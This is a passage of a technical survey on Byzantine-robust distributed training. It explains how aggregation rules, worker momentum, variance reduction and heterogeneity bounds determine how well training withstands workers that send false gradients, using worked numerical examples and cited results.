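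But the server has to know how large to draw the balls. If ρ were 100, the three ranges would be ten times as wide and would all overlap, so the server should output 12 instead of 4. Jain and colleagues' examples meet this condition in various ways. In one, the clean data follow a bell curve of known width. In another, the data are random networks whose spread depends on the probability that the method estimates, so a rough first estimate of the probability also gives the spread. Honest gradients generally have no such link between their spread and the quantity being estimated.

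Knowing the spread can therefore replace knowing the number of attackers. Jain and colleagues give a simple method for each case when estimating the mean of a single variable. If the share of false samples is known, the server uses a trimmed mean. If the spread is known, the server keeps removing the sample farthest from the mean until the rest are no more spread out than honest samples should be. Both methods achieve a squared error of order δσ², the same order as the bound for an agnostic robust aggregator. Here σ² is the variance of the clean data.

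If the server knows neither the number of attackers nor how closely the honest workers agree, no method can guarantee this error. The proof, which resembles the one in *Learning from History*, uses a set of samples in which a tenth have a large value that could be either genuine or false.

### Can the data reveal the spread?

The impossibility result allows the clean data to have any distribution. Under stronger assumptions, the spread can be estimated even when some samples are false. *Robust and efficient mean estimation* (2020) describes a method that splits the samples into groups and estimates the standard deviation within each. It uses these estimates to choose the number of groups, so it needs neither the number of false samples nor the spread. Such a method has to exclude cases like the one above, where a tenth of the clean data may lie far from the rest. *Robust subgaussian estimation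 of a mean vector in nearly linear time* (2019) notes that the spread can be estimated robustly, but avoids doing so because it would require stronger assumptions.

These assumptions are hard to justify when workers hold different data. The server receives one vector from each worker, and it can learn little from one hospital's patients about how unusual another hospital's might be.

Even when a good estimate is possible, the server may be unable to tell how good it is. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, study a model where the noise follows a bell curve. They note that not knowing the share of false samples does not worsen the best achievable rate of error, but it makes confidence intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value with a stated probability, much wider. If the noise level σ is also unknown, the intervals'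 width cannot shrink faster than σ/n^(1/8). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.32σ with n = 10,000 samples, compared with 0.01σ at the usual rate for clean data, σ/√n. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) traces the problem to false samples that make a bell curve centred on zero look like one centred elsewhere.

### Training without a count

Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, present a training method that needs no estimate of the attackers' share. It assumes that all workers draw from the same data and that no honest gradient is ever farther than a known distance from the true one. The server uses that distance to set a threshold T, and combines the vectors as follows:

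1. Find a vector that has more than half of all the vectors within T/2 of it.
2. Average all vectors within T of that vector.
3. If no such vector exists, output zero.

With 15 workers at 0 and 10 at 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives 0 and a threshold of 2 gives 0.4. The server uses its knowledge of the noise to choose which explanation to accept, as it would use its assumed number of attackers in a trimmed mean.

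The method also needs a step size that doesn't depend on δ, so it divides a constant by the square root of the sum of squared lengths of all the combined gradients so far. Dorfman and colleagues prove that the method's error is nearly the best possible under their assumptions. With many workers, the squared error scales with δ² instead of δ, because a strict limit on honest gradients leaves attackers less room to distort the combined gradient. But the rule uses a fixed threshold, and they show that it is not (f, κ)-robust.

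A server with clean data can also do without the number of attackers. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) requires no assumption about the share of attackers, but its server needs a trusted reference dataset on which to compare the workers' models by their loss. In the paper's tests, it beat the trimmed mean, the median and Krum under most attacks. Chen and colleagues object that such data may resemble the workers' private data, which distributed training is often meant to keep off the server.

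The problem remains open for rules without such extra information. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) still requires a trimming level at least as large as the attackers' share, and lists adapting to an unknown share as future work.

The number of attackers can also change during training if different workers take part in each round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the limit on attackers then applies to each round's participants, not to the whole population. Suppose ten of 100 devices are attackers and the server picks 20 devices at random each round. The average number of attackers is two, but 32% of rounds have more. About one round in 40 has more than four, and about one in 2,500 has more than six. A rule that assumes six would rarely assume too few, but in a typical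 round with two attackers, raising the assumed number from two to six would raise the smallest possible κ from 0.125 to 0.5.

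## Do honest workers' gradients come to agree during training?

Honest workers' gradients can come to agree if the model has enough parameters to fit all their data at once, but many kinds of training don't meet this condition. In language-model pretraining, most batches contain new text, so gradients stay noisy however large the model is. Even when gradients move closer together, the gradients themselves may shrink faster than the differences between them. Workers can remove much of the noise by averaging their gradients over time, but this doesn't remove differences caused by workers having different kinds of data.

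### How one model can fit everyone's data

Suppose two hospitals train a model with a single parameter w. Hospital A's loss is (w − 1)²/2 and hospital B's is (w − 3)²/2. Their gradients are w − 1 and w − 3, which differ by 2 at every w. At w = 2, which minimizes the average loss, the mean gradient is zero, but the hospitals still send 1 and −1.

If the model instead has a separate parameter for each hospital's kind of patient, the losses are (u − 1)²/2 and (v − 3)²/2, and both reach their minimum at u = 1 and v = 3. A smooth loss has a gradient of zero at its minimum, so both hospitals send zero there and agree exactly. More generally, if an overparameterised model has one setting of the parameters that minimises every honest worker's loss, every honest gradient is zero at that setting.

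In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues turn this into a growth condition on the honest workers' full gradients:

average squared distance to their mean ≤ B² · (squared length of their mean)

This is the earlier two-part bound without the G² term. At the optimum the right-hand side is zero, so all the gradients must be zero too. The one-parameter model violates the condition for every B, because at w = 2 the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 0. The two-parameter model satisfies it with B² = 1. If training starts at u = v = 0, both sides equal 2.5 at the start, 0.625 halfway to the optimum, and zero at the optimum.

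B² is zero if the honest gradients are identical and large if they mostly cancel in the average. If 20 honest workers send gradients of equal length and each gradient affects a separate set of parameters, B² is 19. A large model can therefore satisfy the condition with a B² too large to be useful, since the convergence theorem that uses the condition requires B² to be small.

The growth condition is also why we want an agnostic rule. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that attacks become easier to detect as honest gradients converge, especially late in training. Only a rule whose error shrinks with their spread can take advantage of this.

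### Spread can shrink and still outgrow the gradient

"Agreement" can refer to the spread of the honest workers' gradients or to the ratio of that spread to the squared length of their mean gradient, and one can fall while the other rises. If the spread falls from 100 to 4 while the squared length of the mean gradient falls from 100 to 1, the ratio rises from 1 to 4.

Sampling noise often behaves this way. For example, suppose a model learns only the probability p of an event whose true probability is 0.7. With the standard loss for predicting probabilities, an example contributes a gradient of p − 1 if the event happens and p if it doesn't.

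| Model's estimate p | Variance of single-example gradients | Squared mean gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 5.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 21 |
| 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.0001 | 2,100 |

The noise never changes, but the gradient shrinks as the model improves, so the relative noise grows without limit.

When a server is under attack, its aggregation error is at most κ times the absolute spread. If the relative spread is below 1/κ, this error is shorter than the honest mean, so the rule's output is guaranteed to lie within 90 degrees of that mean and the next step still goes the right way. With ten attackers among 100 workers, self-adjusting clipping has a κ of 0.29, so the guarantee holds when the relative spread is below about 3.5.

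### What researchers have measured

Karimireddy and colleagues measured B² while training networks with layers of different widths on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used the geometric median to combine the gradients in the presence of attackers. Wider networks had a lower B² and reached a lower training loss.

This supports the idea that extra parameters let one model suit different workers. But it is a single experiment on an easy dataset, which modern networks can fit almost perfectly. It also measures a ratio, not how far the absolute spread fell. The paper's claim that the growth condition holds in most realistic settings goes well beyond this evidence.

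Later measurements mostly concern sampling noise. Researchers usually report the gradient noise scale:

noise scale = (variance of single-example gradients) / (squared length of the full gradient)

The variance here is summed over all parameters. The noise scale is the batch size at which the noise in a batch gradient is as large as the gradient itself. In the example above, it rises from about 5 to 2,100.

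In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) published noise-scale measurements from 433 training runs of image classifiers, language models with up to a billion parameters, and image generators. They estimated the noise scale by comparing the squared length of one processor's gradient with that of the average over all processors, which contains less noise. A server under attack could not rely on this estimate, because attackers would contribute to both lengths.

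The noise scale rose during training. It reached up to a million tokens (pieces of text) for the language models, tens of thousands of images for the classifiers and hundreds of images for the generators. Small and large models had about the same noise scale at the same training loss. Larger models ended with a higher noise scale mainly because they reached a lower loss. Widening a network reduced B² in the MNIST experiment, but it did not reduce relative sampling noise in these experiments.

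The classifiers are a useful test because they had at least 11 million parameters and trained on the same 50,000 images 200 times, which are good conditions for fitting every image. The relative noise still became very large. If a network fits every image, each image's gradient shrinks towards zero, so rising relative noise means the full gradient shrinks even faster.

These figures also show how far apart separate workers' gradients can be. If N workers share a batch as large as the noise scale, each has 1/N of the batch, so its relative noise, the noise in its gradient divided by the squared length of the full gradient, is N. Aach and colleagues trained their language models on eight processors. Some of the best runs used batches of about a million tokens and ended with noise scales between half a million and a million. One processor's gradient then had a relative noise of roughly 4 to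 8, above the limit of 3.5 in the earlier example. If 100 workers shared the same batch, it would be about 50 to 100.

The exact values call for some caution. Aach and colleagues found that raising the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed the noise scale almost tenfold, and they ran most settings only once. The noise scale is also a ratio, so a rise in it could mean either that the noise grew or that the gradient shrank. The dataset includes both quantities separately, so other researchers can check which one changed.

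### Evidence from critical batch sizes

A related measure is the critical batch size, the largest batch that a model can use without learning less from each token. In theory, noisier gradients justify larger batches, so the critical batch size should follow the noise scale. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

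They took checkpoints from different stages of training and trained each one for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The critical batch size was the largest one that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss for smaller batches. It started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. For the smaller model, it reached half that value after 168 billion tokens of training.

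The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower. It followed a broadly similar course for the smaller model but not for the larger one. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the noise scale as useful for intuition about critical batch size, but not as an exact estimate.

This criticism concerns using the noise scale to choose a batch size. The noise scale still measures relative sampling noise, by definition. The critical batch size is weaker evidence about agreement, since it also depends on the optimiser and the curvature of the loss. But the mismatch for the larger model means that a steady rise in relative noise has not yet been established for language models of every size.

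In all these language-model runs, the processors drew on the same data, so the measurements provide no evidence about heterogeneity between workers. The MNIST experiment is still the most direct evidence on that question.

### Why new data keep gradients noisy

The argument about overparameterised models assumes that the model can fit the examples it trains on. In pretraining, the model sees most examples about once, so it cannot already have fitted them when it trains on them. For instance, Aach and colleagues' language models trained on 20 billion tokens from a set of 100 billion.

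A larger model predicts new text better, but text is partly unpredictable, like the event with probability 0.7. Many continuations can follow "She was born in", and a model that gives each its correct probability still gets a non-zero gradient from whichever one appears. The gradient is zero only on average over all continuations, so sampling noise remains at the optimum.

Workers that draw at random from the same text have the same full gradient. Their computed gradients differ only because of sampling noise, which larger batches or averaging over time can reduce.

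### Where agreement should not be expected

Workers with different data may still disagree at the optimum if the model is too small, as with the single parameter w, or if their labels conflict. Suppose two hospitals have the same scan, but one labels it as diseased and the other as healthy. If the model predicts disease with probability p, the hospitals' gradients with respect to the model's output are p − 1 and p, which always differ by 1. Extra parameters can't remove this difference, because any model gives the same output for the same input.

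Honest workers' gradients can also keep disagreeing because users have different aims. If some users want short answers to a question and others want long ones, the shared optimum is a compromise, and each group's gradients push the model away from it. The model could satisfy both groups if its input also identified the user's group, but it would then be learning two behaviours.

In all these cases, the G² term in the two-part bound is above zero. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) notes that this bound lets the spread grow with the gradient, so workers may disagree strongly early in training. An agnostic rule adapts to the disagreement that remains at the optimum but cannot remove it.

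### Worker momentum

Workers can produce some agreement themselves through momentum. Let α be the weight that a worker's running average gives to the newest gradient, which is 1 − β in the earlier notation. A gradient from k rounds ago then has a weight of α(1 − α)ᵏ. The noise in different rounds is independent, so its variance in the average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which approaches

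α/(2 − α) · σ²

Karimireddy and colleagues' *Learning from History* describes this more simply as a reduction by a factor α, since the worker averages over roughly its last 1/α gradients. For α = 0.1 the exact factor is 0.053, the same as with batches 19 times as large, but momentum needs no extra gradient computations.

Averaging over rounds does not remove heterogeneity. If a hospital's full gradient differs from the mean in the same way every round, its running average differs in that way too. In the earlier example with σ² = 4 and ζ² = 1, momentum with α = 0.1 reduces the spread from 10 to 2.4, of which 2 comes from heterogeneity.

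Momentum also exposes attackers who hide small shifts in the noise. In the bucketing paper's tests with five attackers among 25 workers, this attack shifts the honest mean by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is hard to notice in one round. If the attackers repeat the shift, averaging does not reduce it, but with α = 0.1 averaging does reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 23% of its original value. The shift is then slightly larger than one standard deviation, and the attackers would have to make it about four times smaller to stay as well hidden as before.

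The drawback is that old gradients were computed at old parameters, so they may point in the wrong direction if the model has moved far since then. The proof in *Learning from History* therefore makes α proportional to the step size, so that a worker averages over more rounds only if the model moves less in each. The step size and α both shrink as the planned number of rounds grows. If the run is long enough, quadrupling the number of rounds halves α and so roughly halves the remaining noise variance.

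### The cost of ignoring history

*Learning from History* also proves that some use of history is necessary. The theorem covers every method whose result would not change if someone shuffled the gradients among the workers in each round. This includes the medians, the trimmed mean and Krum when they combine raw gradients. It also includes centred clipping of raw gradients, even though the server starts each round from its previous output, because that output does not depend on which worker sent which gradient.

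For any such method, Karimireddy and colleagues construct a problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order

δσ²/μ

however long training lasts. Here μ is the strong convexity of the loss, which measures how steeply it rises around the optimum. At distance r from the optimum, the loss is at least μr²/2 above its minimum. All honest workers in the theorem draw on the same data, so the error comes entirely from sampling noise.

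The earlier example with eighteen zeros and two values of 22.4 shows why. The honest mean is 0 if attackers sent the large values, and 2.24 on average if honest workers drew them by chance.

Now suppose this continues for many rounds, with μx added to every value, where x is the model's parameter. The optimum is 0 in the first case and −2.24/μ in the second. A method that doesn't use information about which worker sent which value behaves the same way in both cases, so it ends at the same x. In at least one case, that x is at least 1.12/μ from the optimum, and the loss is at least 0.6/μ above its minimum.

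Running averages distinguish the two cases. If all workers are honest, every worker's average of the random part settles near 2.24. If attackers send the large values, the honest workers' averages stay at exactly 0, while the attackers' averages would be 22.4 with two attackers and still 11.2 with four taking turns. The median of the running averages is therefore about right in both cases.

To keep up the imitation in every round, there must be enough attackers to match rounds in which many honest workers would happen to draw the large value. The theorem therefore assumes at least 4(1 + log t) attackers for t rounds, or 32 for a thousand rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) rightly describes the theorem as a limit on what such methods can guarantee, not as proof that they fail on every problem. The theorem holds even when all honest workers share the same data, although that paper associates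 it with heterogeneous data.

History helps only if the attackers are the same workers in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different group could attack each round, the lower bound would apply to every method, even those that use history. Attackers who could rejoin under new names would have the same advantage, so the server needs some way to register participants.

### Do momenta drift apart on unlike data?

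Xu and colleagues argue that worker momentum is unsuitable when workers hold different data. They say that the workers' running averages then diverge, which can weaken or even break robust aggregation, and that the existing guarantees assume identical data. In their method, workers therefore send raw gradients, and the server applies momentum after the robust rule.

The guarantees do not all assume identical data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved convergence with worker momentum on unlike data in the bucketing paper, up to an error of order δζ² that no method can avoid in general. Allouah and colleagues bound the drift directly. If the heterogeneity is at most G² throughout training, the average squared distance of h honest workers' momenta to their mean is in expectation at most

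3 · α/(2 − α) · (1 + 1/h) · σ² + 3G²

The first term shrinks with α, and the second stays the same. Neither grows with the number of rounds, so the momenta cannot drift apart indefinitely.

Momentum does not amplify heterogeneity. Without sampling noise, the difference between a worker's momentum and the mean momentum is a weighted sum of the past differences between that worker's gradient and the mean gradient. The weights are nonnegative and add up to at most 1, so the momentum difference cannot be larger than the largest of those gradient differences.

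PyTorch's version of momentum can make workers seem to disagree more. With β = 0.9, it can make the squared distances between workers' vectors a hundred times as large, but only because it makes all the vectors ten times as long.

The objection is partly right, because once momentum has removed most of the noise, heterogeneity makes up most of the spread that attackers can exploit. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) likewise finds that tuning the momentum controls the drift from sampling noise and added privacy noise, but leaves a term due to heterogeneity. Momentum also includes past gradients, so if workers' full gradients start to agree, their running averages take about 1/α rounds to reflect this.

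Moving momentum to the server does not solve this problem, because the robust rule then receives gradients with all of their noise and heterogeneity. Shuffling the workers would not change the result, so the lower bound of order δσ²/μ applies. Server momentum can speed up training, but Xu and colleagues conclude that it cannot lower the error floor set by the aggregation rule.

Their other reason for server momentum is that phones and similar devices take part only occasionally, so it is inconvenient for each to maintain a running average. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026), the server stores every worker's latest momentum instead. In each round it updates the averages of the workers taking part, slightly shrinks those of the absent workers, and applies the robust rule to all the averages.

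This also keeps attackers in the minority. If 20 of 100 workers are attackers and the server picks ten workers at random each round, attackers make up at least half of the group in about one round in 40. No robust rule can work from such a group alone, but attackers always account for 20% of the 100 stored averages. However, the averages of workers who rarely take part become outdated.

### Variance reduction

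Worker momentum leaves old gradients as they were, although the model has since moved. Variance reduction instead updates an earlier estimate by the amount that the gradient has changed. The method Byz-VR-MARINA, from *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines*, combines this idea with an agnostic robust aggregator. After the server moves the parameters from x to x′, a round works as follows:

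1. With a small probability p, all workers compute and send their full gradients at x′.
2. Otherwise, each worker draws a batch and computes its gradient at both x and x′. It sends the server's last output plus the difference between the two.
3. The server combines the vectors with the agnostic rule, and takes the next step.

Using the same batch at both points removes most of the noise. Suppose two examples have the losses (w − 1)²/2 and (w − 5)²/2. At w = 2 their gradients are 1 and −3, so a worker that draws only one example gets a very noisy estimate. If w moves to 2.1, the gradients become 1.1 and −2.9. Both change by 0.1, so either example gives the right update.

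The changes usually differ somewhat between examples, because some losses curve more than others. If one loss is three times as curved as the other, the changes are 0.1 and 0.3. Halving the step makes them 0.05 and 0.15, which cuts the variance to a quarter. The noise therefore shrinks toward zero as the server's steps get shorter.

In such a round, each honest worker's vector is the server's last output plus that worker's estimate of the change in its gradient, so the vectors can be very close together when the steps are short. When the workers next send full gradients, the vectors again reflect the full effect of any differences in the workers' data. An agnostic rule adjusts to both kinds of round.

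Full gradients take a lot of computation, so p must be small. If a worker has 10,000 examples, uses batches of 32 and sets p to 0.0032, it computes about 96 single-example gradients per round on average, compared with 32 for ordinary training. But p cannot be zero, because rounds that use differences carry forward any error in the server's last output, and only a round of full gradients replaces that output.

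This makes the method hard to use in pretraining, where a pass over all the data may be the entire training run. Otsuka and colleagues consider methods inefficient for deep learning in general if they need full gradients or very large batches. *Learning from History* adds the same kind of correction to worker momentum without computing full gradients. Before averaging in its new gradient, each worker adjusts its old average by the difference between its current batch's gradients at the new and old parameters. This requires two gradient computations per batch.

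Gradient differences also make it easier to set a clipping radius. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, clips them to extend Byz-VR-MARINA to rounds in which only some workers take part. If no example's gradient can change by more than L times the distance the parameters move, an honest worker's gradient difference is at most L‖x′ − x‖. The server computes the step from x to x′, so with an upper bound on L it can set a radius that shrinks as the steps get shorter, even when attackers outnumber honest workers in a round.

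## What does growing agreement buy in convergence?

Training can reach the exact optimum despite attackers if every honest gradient is zero there and the aggregation error shrinks along with the gradients. An agnostic rule's error shrinks this way without any input about how far training has progressed. With a preset clipping radius, attackers can stop training at a distance from the optimum proportional to the radius. Exact convergence also requires that honest gradients don't differ too much relative to their mean. The more they differ, the fewer attackers any method can withstand.

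### Where a preset radius stops

Suppose 25 workers, five of them attackers, train a model with one parameter x. Ten honest workers have the gradient 0.5x and the other ten have 1.5x. The mean of the honest gradients is x and their average squared distance from it is 0.25x², so the growth condition holds with B² = 0.25 and G = 0. All honest workers share the optimum x = 0. Training starts at x = 5 with a step size of 0.5.

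If the server uses centred clipping with a radius of 10 around the reference point 0, the attackers can send −10 in every round. No honest gradient is longer than 10 either, so nothing is clipped and the output is (20x − 50)/25 = 0.8x − 2. This is zero at x = 2.5, where training stops. The attackers could also spoil a perfectly trained model, because at x = 0 the output is −2 and the next step moves the parameter to 1. Using the last output as the reference point doesn't help, since that output is also zero once the parameter stops moving.

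With five attackers among 25 workers, self-adjusting clipping has κ = 1, so its squared error is at most 0.25x² and its output lies between 0.5x and 1.5x. A step of 0.5 times that output removes at least a quarter of the remaining distance, whatever the attackers send.

Sending −10 does less harm than this guarantee allows. The trimmed mean and self-adjusting clipping both output 0.83x, so the attack only slows training.

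| Round | Preset radius of 10 | Trimmed mean or self-adjusting clipping | Worst case for κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.92 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 2.69 | 0.34 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 2.52 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 2.50 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

A smaller preset radius τ brings the stopping point closer, to τ/4, but slows training when gradients are large. With a radius of 1, the output under this attack is at most 0.6. A run that started at x = 1,000 would move by at most 0.3 per round and need more than 3,300 rounds to reach the stopping point.

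### The general argument

The same reasoning works for models with many parameters. Let g be the honest mean gradient and e the rule's error, and suppose for now that workers use all their data, so there is no sampling noise. Gaucher and colleagues combine the definition of κ with the two-part bound on heterogeneity to get

‖e‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖g‖²

The server therefore receives an inexact gradient whose error has a fixed part and a part that shrinks with the gradient. Optimisation theory covers such gradients, so the rest of the proof can leave out the attackers.

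Let L be the smoothness of the honest workers' average loss, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. With a step size γ of at most 1/L, one step gives

new loss ≤ old loss − (γ/2)‖g‖² + (γ/2)‖e‖²

The step makes progress whenever the error is shorter than the gradient. If the loss is also strongly convex with constant μ, then ‖g‖² is at least 2μ times the gap between the current loss and its minimum. Substituting both bounds gives

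new gap ≤ (1 − γμ(1 − κB²)) · old gap + γκG²/2

If κB² is below 1, each round multiplies the old gap by a factor below 1, which is called linear convergence. The last term adds a fixed amount per round, so the gap settles at or below

κG² / (2μ(1 − κB²))

This is the error floor that *Robust Distributed Learning* proves. When G = 0 there is no floor, and the gap goes to zero.

The agnostic definition requires an error that shrinks with both the spread and the attackers' share. Exact convergence needs only the first property, so even a plain median can achieve it. In the example above, the median outputs 0.5x under the attack and still reaches 0. An error that also shrinks with the attackers' share lets the server tolerate a larger B². With one attacker among 100 workers, the proven coefficients allow B² up to 0.24 for the geometric median, 16 for the trimmed mean and 48 for self-adjusting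 clipping.

The factor 1 − κB² also slows training. If κB² is 0.9, the guarantee requires about ten times as many rounds as it would without attackers. *Robust Distributed Learning* reports some slowing in experiments but leaves open whether every robust method must slow training.

Accelerated gradient methods, which reuse earlier steps to move faster, are more sensitive to this kind of error. The number of rounds needed is proportional to L/μ for ordinary gradient descent, but only to about √(L/μ) for accelerated methods. Gaucher and colleagues prove that a robust accelerated method keeps this advantage if κB² is below about √(μ/L). When L/μ = 100, it needs roughly a tenth as many rounds, but κB² must be below about 0.1 instead of 1.

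### Why lasting disagreement leaves an error

If honest workers still disagree at the optimum, an agnostic rule cannot reach it either. Suppose ten honest workers have the gradient x − 1 and ten have x + 1, so G² = 1 and B = 0. If five attackers send −10, the trimmed mean stops at x = 0.33 instead of at the optimum, x = 0. A rule with a preset radius of 10 again stops at 2.5. The honest workers' disagreement causes the trimmed mean's error, but most of the other rule's error comes from its radius.

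Karimireddy and colleagues prove in the bucketing paper that no algorithm can avoid an error of this kind. As in the earlier lower bounds, two situations look identical to the server. In both, twenty workers report the gradient x and five report x − 5:

- If all 25 workers are honest, the mean gradient is x − 1 and the optimum is 1.
- If the five unusual workers are attackers, the optimum is 0.

The best an algorithm can do is x = 0.5, where the loss is 0.125 above its minimum in either case. More gradients or worker momentum would not help, because the five workers behave consistently throughout.

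In general, the unusual workers' gradients differ from the others by ζ/√δ. The two optima are then √δ·ζ/μ apart, and the midpoint has a loss of δζ²/(8μ) above the minimum and a squared gradient of δζ²/4. (The paper prints 4μ instead of 8μ for the loss, which doesn't affect the order of the bound.)

The growth condition rules out this construction because, if all 25 workers are honest, the mean gradient is zero at x = 1 but the workers still send gradients of 1 and −4.

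### Training with noisy gradients

The bucketing paper's convergence theorems cover sampling noise and losses that are not convex. The workers send momenta, and the server combines them with any rule that meets the agnostic definition. After T rounds, the average expected squared gradient length is at most of order

cδζ² + σ · √((LF/T) · (cδ + 1/n)) + LF/T

where F is the gap between the starting loss and its minimum. The last two terms vanish as training continues, while cδζ² remains. It matches the lower bound of order δζ² up to the rule's constant c.

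Attackers also increase the middle term, which accounts for noise. Without them, adding workers reduces the noise because of the 1/n. With ten attackers among 100 workers, the trimmed mean has cδ = 0.42, which is much larger than 1/n = 0.01. Ignoring constants, the noise term is then as large as in an attack-free run with two or three workers. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* proves a lower bound on the number of gradient computations that contains the same cδσ², so better analysis alone cannot remove it.

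The bucketing paper proves that the floor disappears if the growth condition holds with B² below 1/(60cδ). The remaining terms are then divided by 1 − 60cδB² but otherwise unchanged. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this as the first proof that training can reach the optimum when attackers are present and honest workers have different data.

Their proof also shows why the rule must work without the spread ρ² as an input. Under the growth condition, the bound on the spread in each round contains B² times a weighted average of past squared gradient lengths. In the noise-free example, ρ² is about 0.5x², so a server given ρ could estimate its distance from the optimum. The server could try to estimate the gradient's length from its own output, but that output is reliable only if the rule already works without ρ. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the server has no access to these gradient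 lengths, and that agnostic rules don't need them.

### How many attackers the guarantee allows

The 2022 theorem puts a very strict condition on B², requiring 60cδB² to be below 1. In the first example, 60cδB² is 7.5, so the theorem doesn't apply, although training clearly converges. The noise-free argument requires only that κB² be below 1, and in the same example κB² is 0.25.

The table gives the largest share of attackers allowed under each condition. Self-adjusting clipping has c = 1/(1 − 3δ). The last column uses the constant of 4,000 proved in 2021 for centred clipping with an ideal radius.

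| B² | Limit for any method | Self-adjusting clipping, no noise | Self-adjusting clipping, 2022 theorem | c = 4,000, 2022 theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 29% | 5.6% | 0.0017% |
| 1 | 33% | 20% | 1.6% | 0.0004% |
| 3 | 20% | 11% | 0.5% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 8% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.00004% |

With c = 4,000, even B² = 0.25 would require more than 60,000 workers for each attacker. The constants are so loose that the guarantee is then almost useless.

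Karimireddy and colleagues reply that the condition is not a strict constraint in practice, because a smaller B² and a larger ζ² can still bound the heterogeneity in a large region. But a positive ζ² brings back the floor. In the first example, the heterogeneity is at most 6.25 for x between −5 and 5, so B² = 0 and ζ² = 6.25 are valid there. With the constants in their proof, the floor on the squared gradient is then 60cδζ² = 188. This is above the squared gradient at the start, which is 25, so the theorem would apply but its bound would not be useful.

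The second column of the table comes from *Robust Distributed Learning*, which proves that no method can give a guarantee unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

To see why, suppose the model has a parameter w that matters only for patients with a rare disease, and only five of 20 honest hospitals treat such patients. Those five send the gradient w, and the other 15 send 0. Five attackers then send w − 1,000, as if w = 1,000 were best for their patients. The server cannot tell which group of five is honest, and the attackers can replace 1,000 with any number, so the possible error is unlimited.

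The honest gradients in this example all vanish at w = 0, so G = 0. Their mean is w/4 and B² is 3, so the limit on the attackers' share is exactly one fifth, which is their actual share here. *Robust Distributed Learning* states its theorem for G > 0 and uses nearly flat losses for the majority. The exactly flat losses in this example show that the limit also holds when G = 0, so agreement at the optimum is not enough to guarantee convergence. If m honest workers have equal gradients for a parameter and the rest have zero gradient, the limit requires m to be larger than the number of attackers.

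Below the limit, the same paper proves that the unavoidable loss is at least

G²/(8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

A rule with the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), would have a proven floor exactly four times as high and would tolerate every share of attackers below the limit. Self-adjusting clipping has a somewhat larger κ, so its guarantee holds only up to a smaller share, 1/(3 + 2B²).

B² can be large even in simple convex problems. *Robust Distributed Learning* gives a general upper bound of 2L′/μ − 1, where L′ is the largest smoothness constant of any honest worker's loss. If L′/μ is 100, the bound is 199, and guaranteed convergence would require fewer than one attacker per 201 workers. The bound can be far too high. In the first example it is 2, while the true value is 0.25.

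The same paper tested four rules with nearest-neighbour mixing on handwritten digits, with each honest worker holding only one digit. All four failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the workers. A limit below one half fits the theory, and a quarter would correspond to B² = 2. But the researchers could only approximate B, and these rules' coefficients are not the best possible, so the test doesn't confirm the exact formula.

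### Tight bounds from 2026

Ruan and colleagues extended the theory to noisy gradients under the full two-part bound. They proved that the average squared gradient ends at or below a floor of order

(κG² + κσ²) / (1 − κB²)

if workers send raw gradients. Worker momentum removes the σ² part, which otherwise remains even when G = 0.

They also proved that some rules with coefficient κ cannot avoid either part of the floor. Their proof constructs a rule that makes the largest permitted error in every round, always in a harmful direction, so nobody can improve the bound using κ alone. The trimmed mean or another particular rule may still perform better, since it may reach its worst case only for unusual sets of vectors.

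Ruan and colleagues tested the formula by simulating such a worst-case rule on a one-parameter problem. The final error rose with B², and a larger κ narrowed the range of B² for which training worked. This fits the condition κB² < 1, which requires B² to be below 20 for κ = 0.05 and below 5 for κ = 0.2.

A similar floor appears for Muon, an optimiser that reshapes each momentum matrix before taking a step. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* proves an upper bound with a heterogeneity term that no choice of step size or momentum can remove, though this term also vanishes when the fixed part of the heterogeneity is zero.

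*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) derives G and B for linear regression in which each worker draws fresh data every round. Its counterpart of B² is inversely proportional to the batch size, so larger batches can bring κB² below 1 for any fixed κ. The differences between the workers' true parameters still leave an error floor.

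This does not avoid the breakdown limit, because the analysis assumes that every worker's inputs have the same covariance. The workers' average losses then have the same curvature, and only sampling noise makes their gradients differ more as the model moves away from the optimum. In the first example, the curvatures are 0.5 and 1.5 whatever the batch size.

A server can also reduce lasting disagreement by having workers share less of the model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) has each worker fit its own final layer, called a head, while all workers train a common representation of the data. Honest workers' gradients for the shared part become more similar as the representation improves, and the bound has no fixed term for differences between workers' ideal models, though errors from finite data and noisy gradients remain.

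### If the attackers change places

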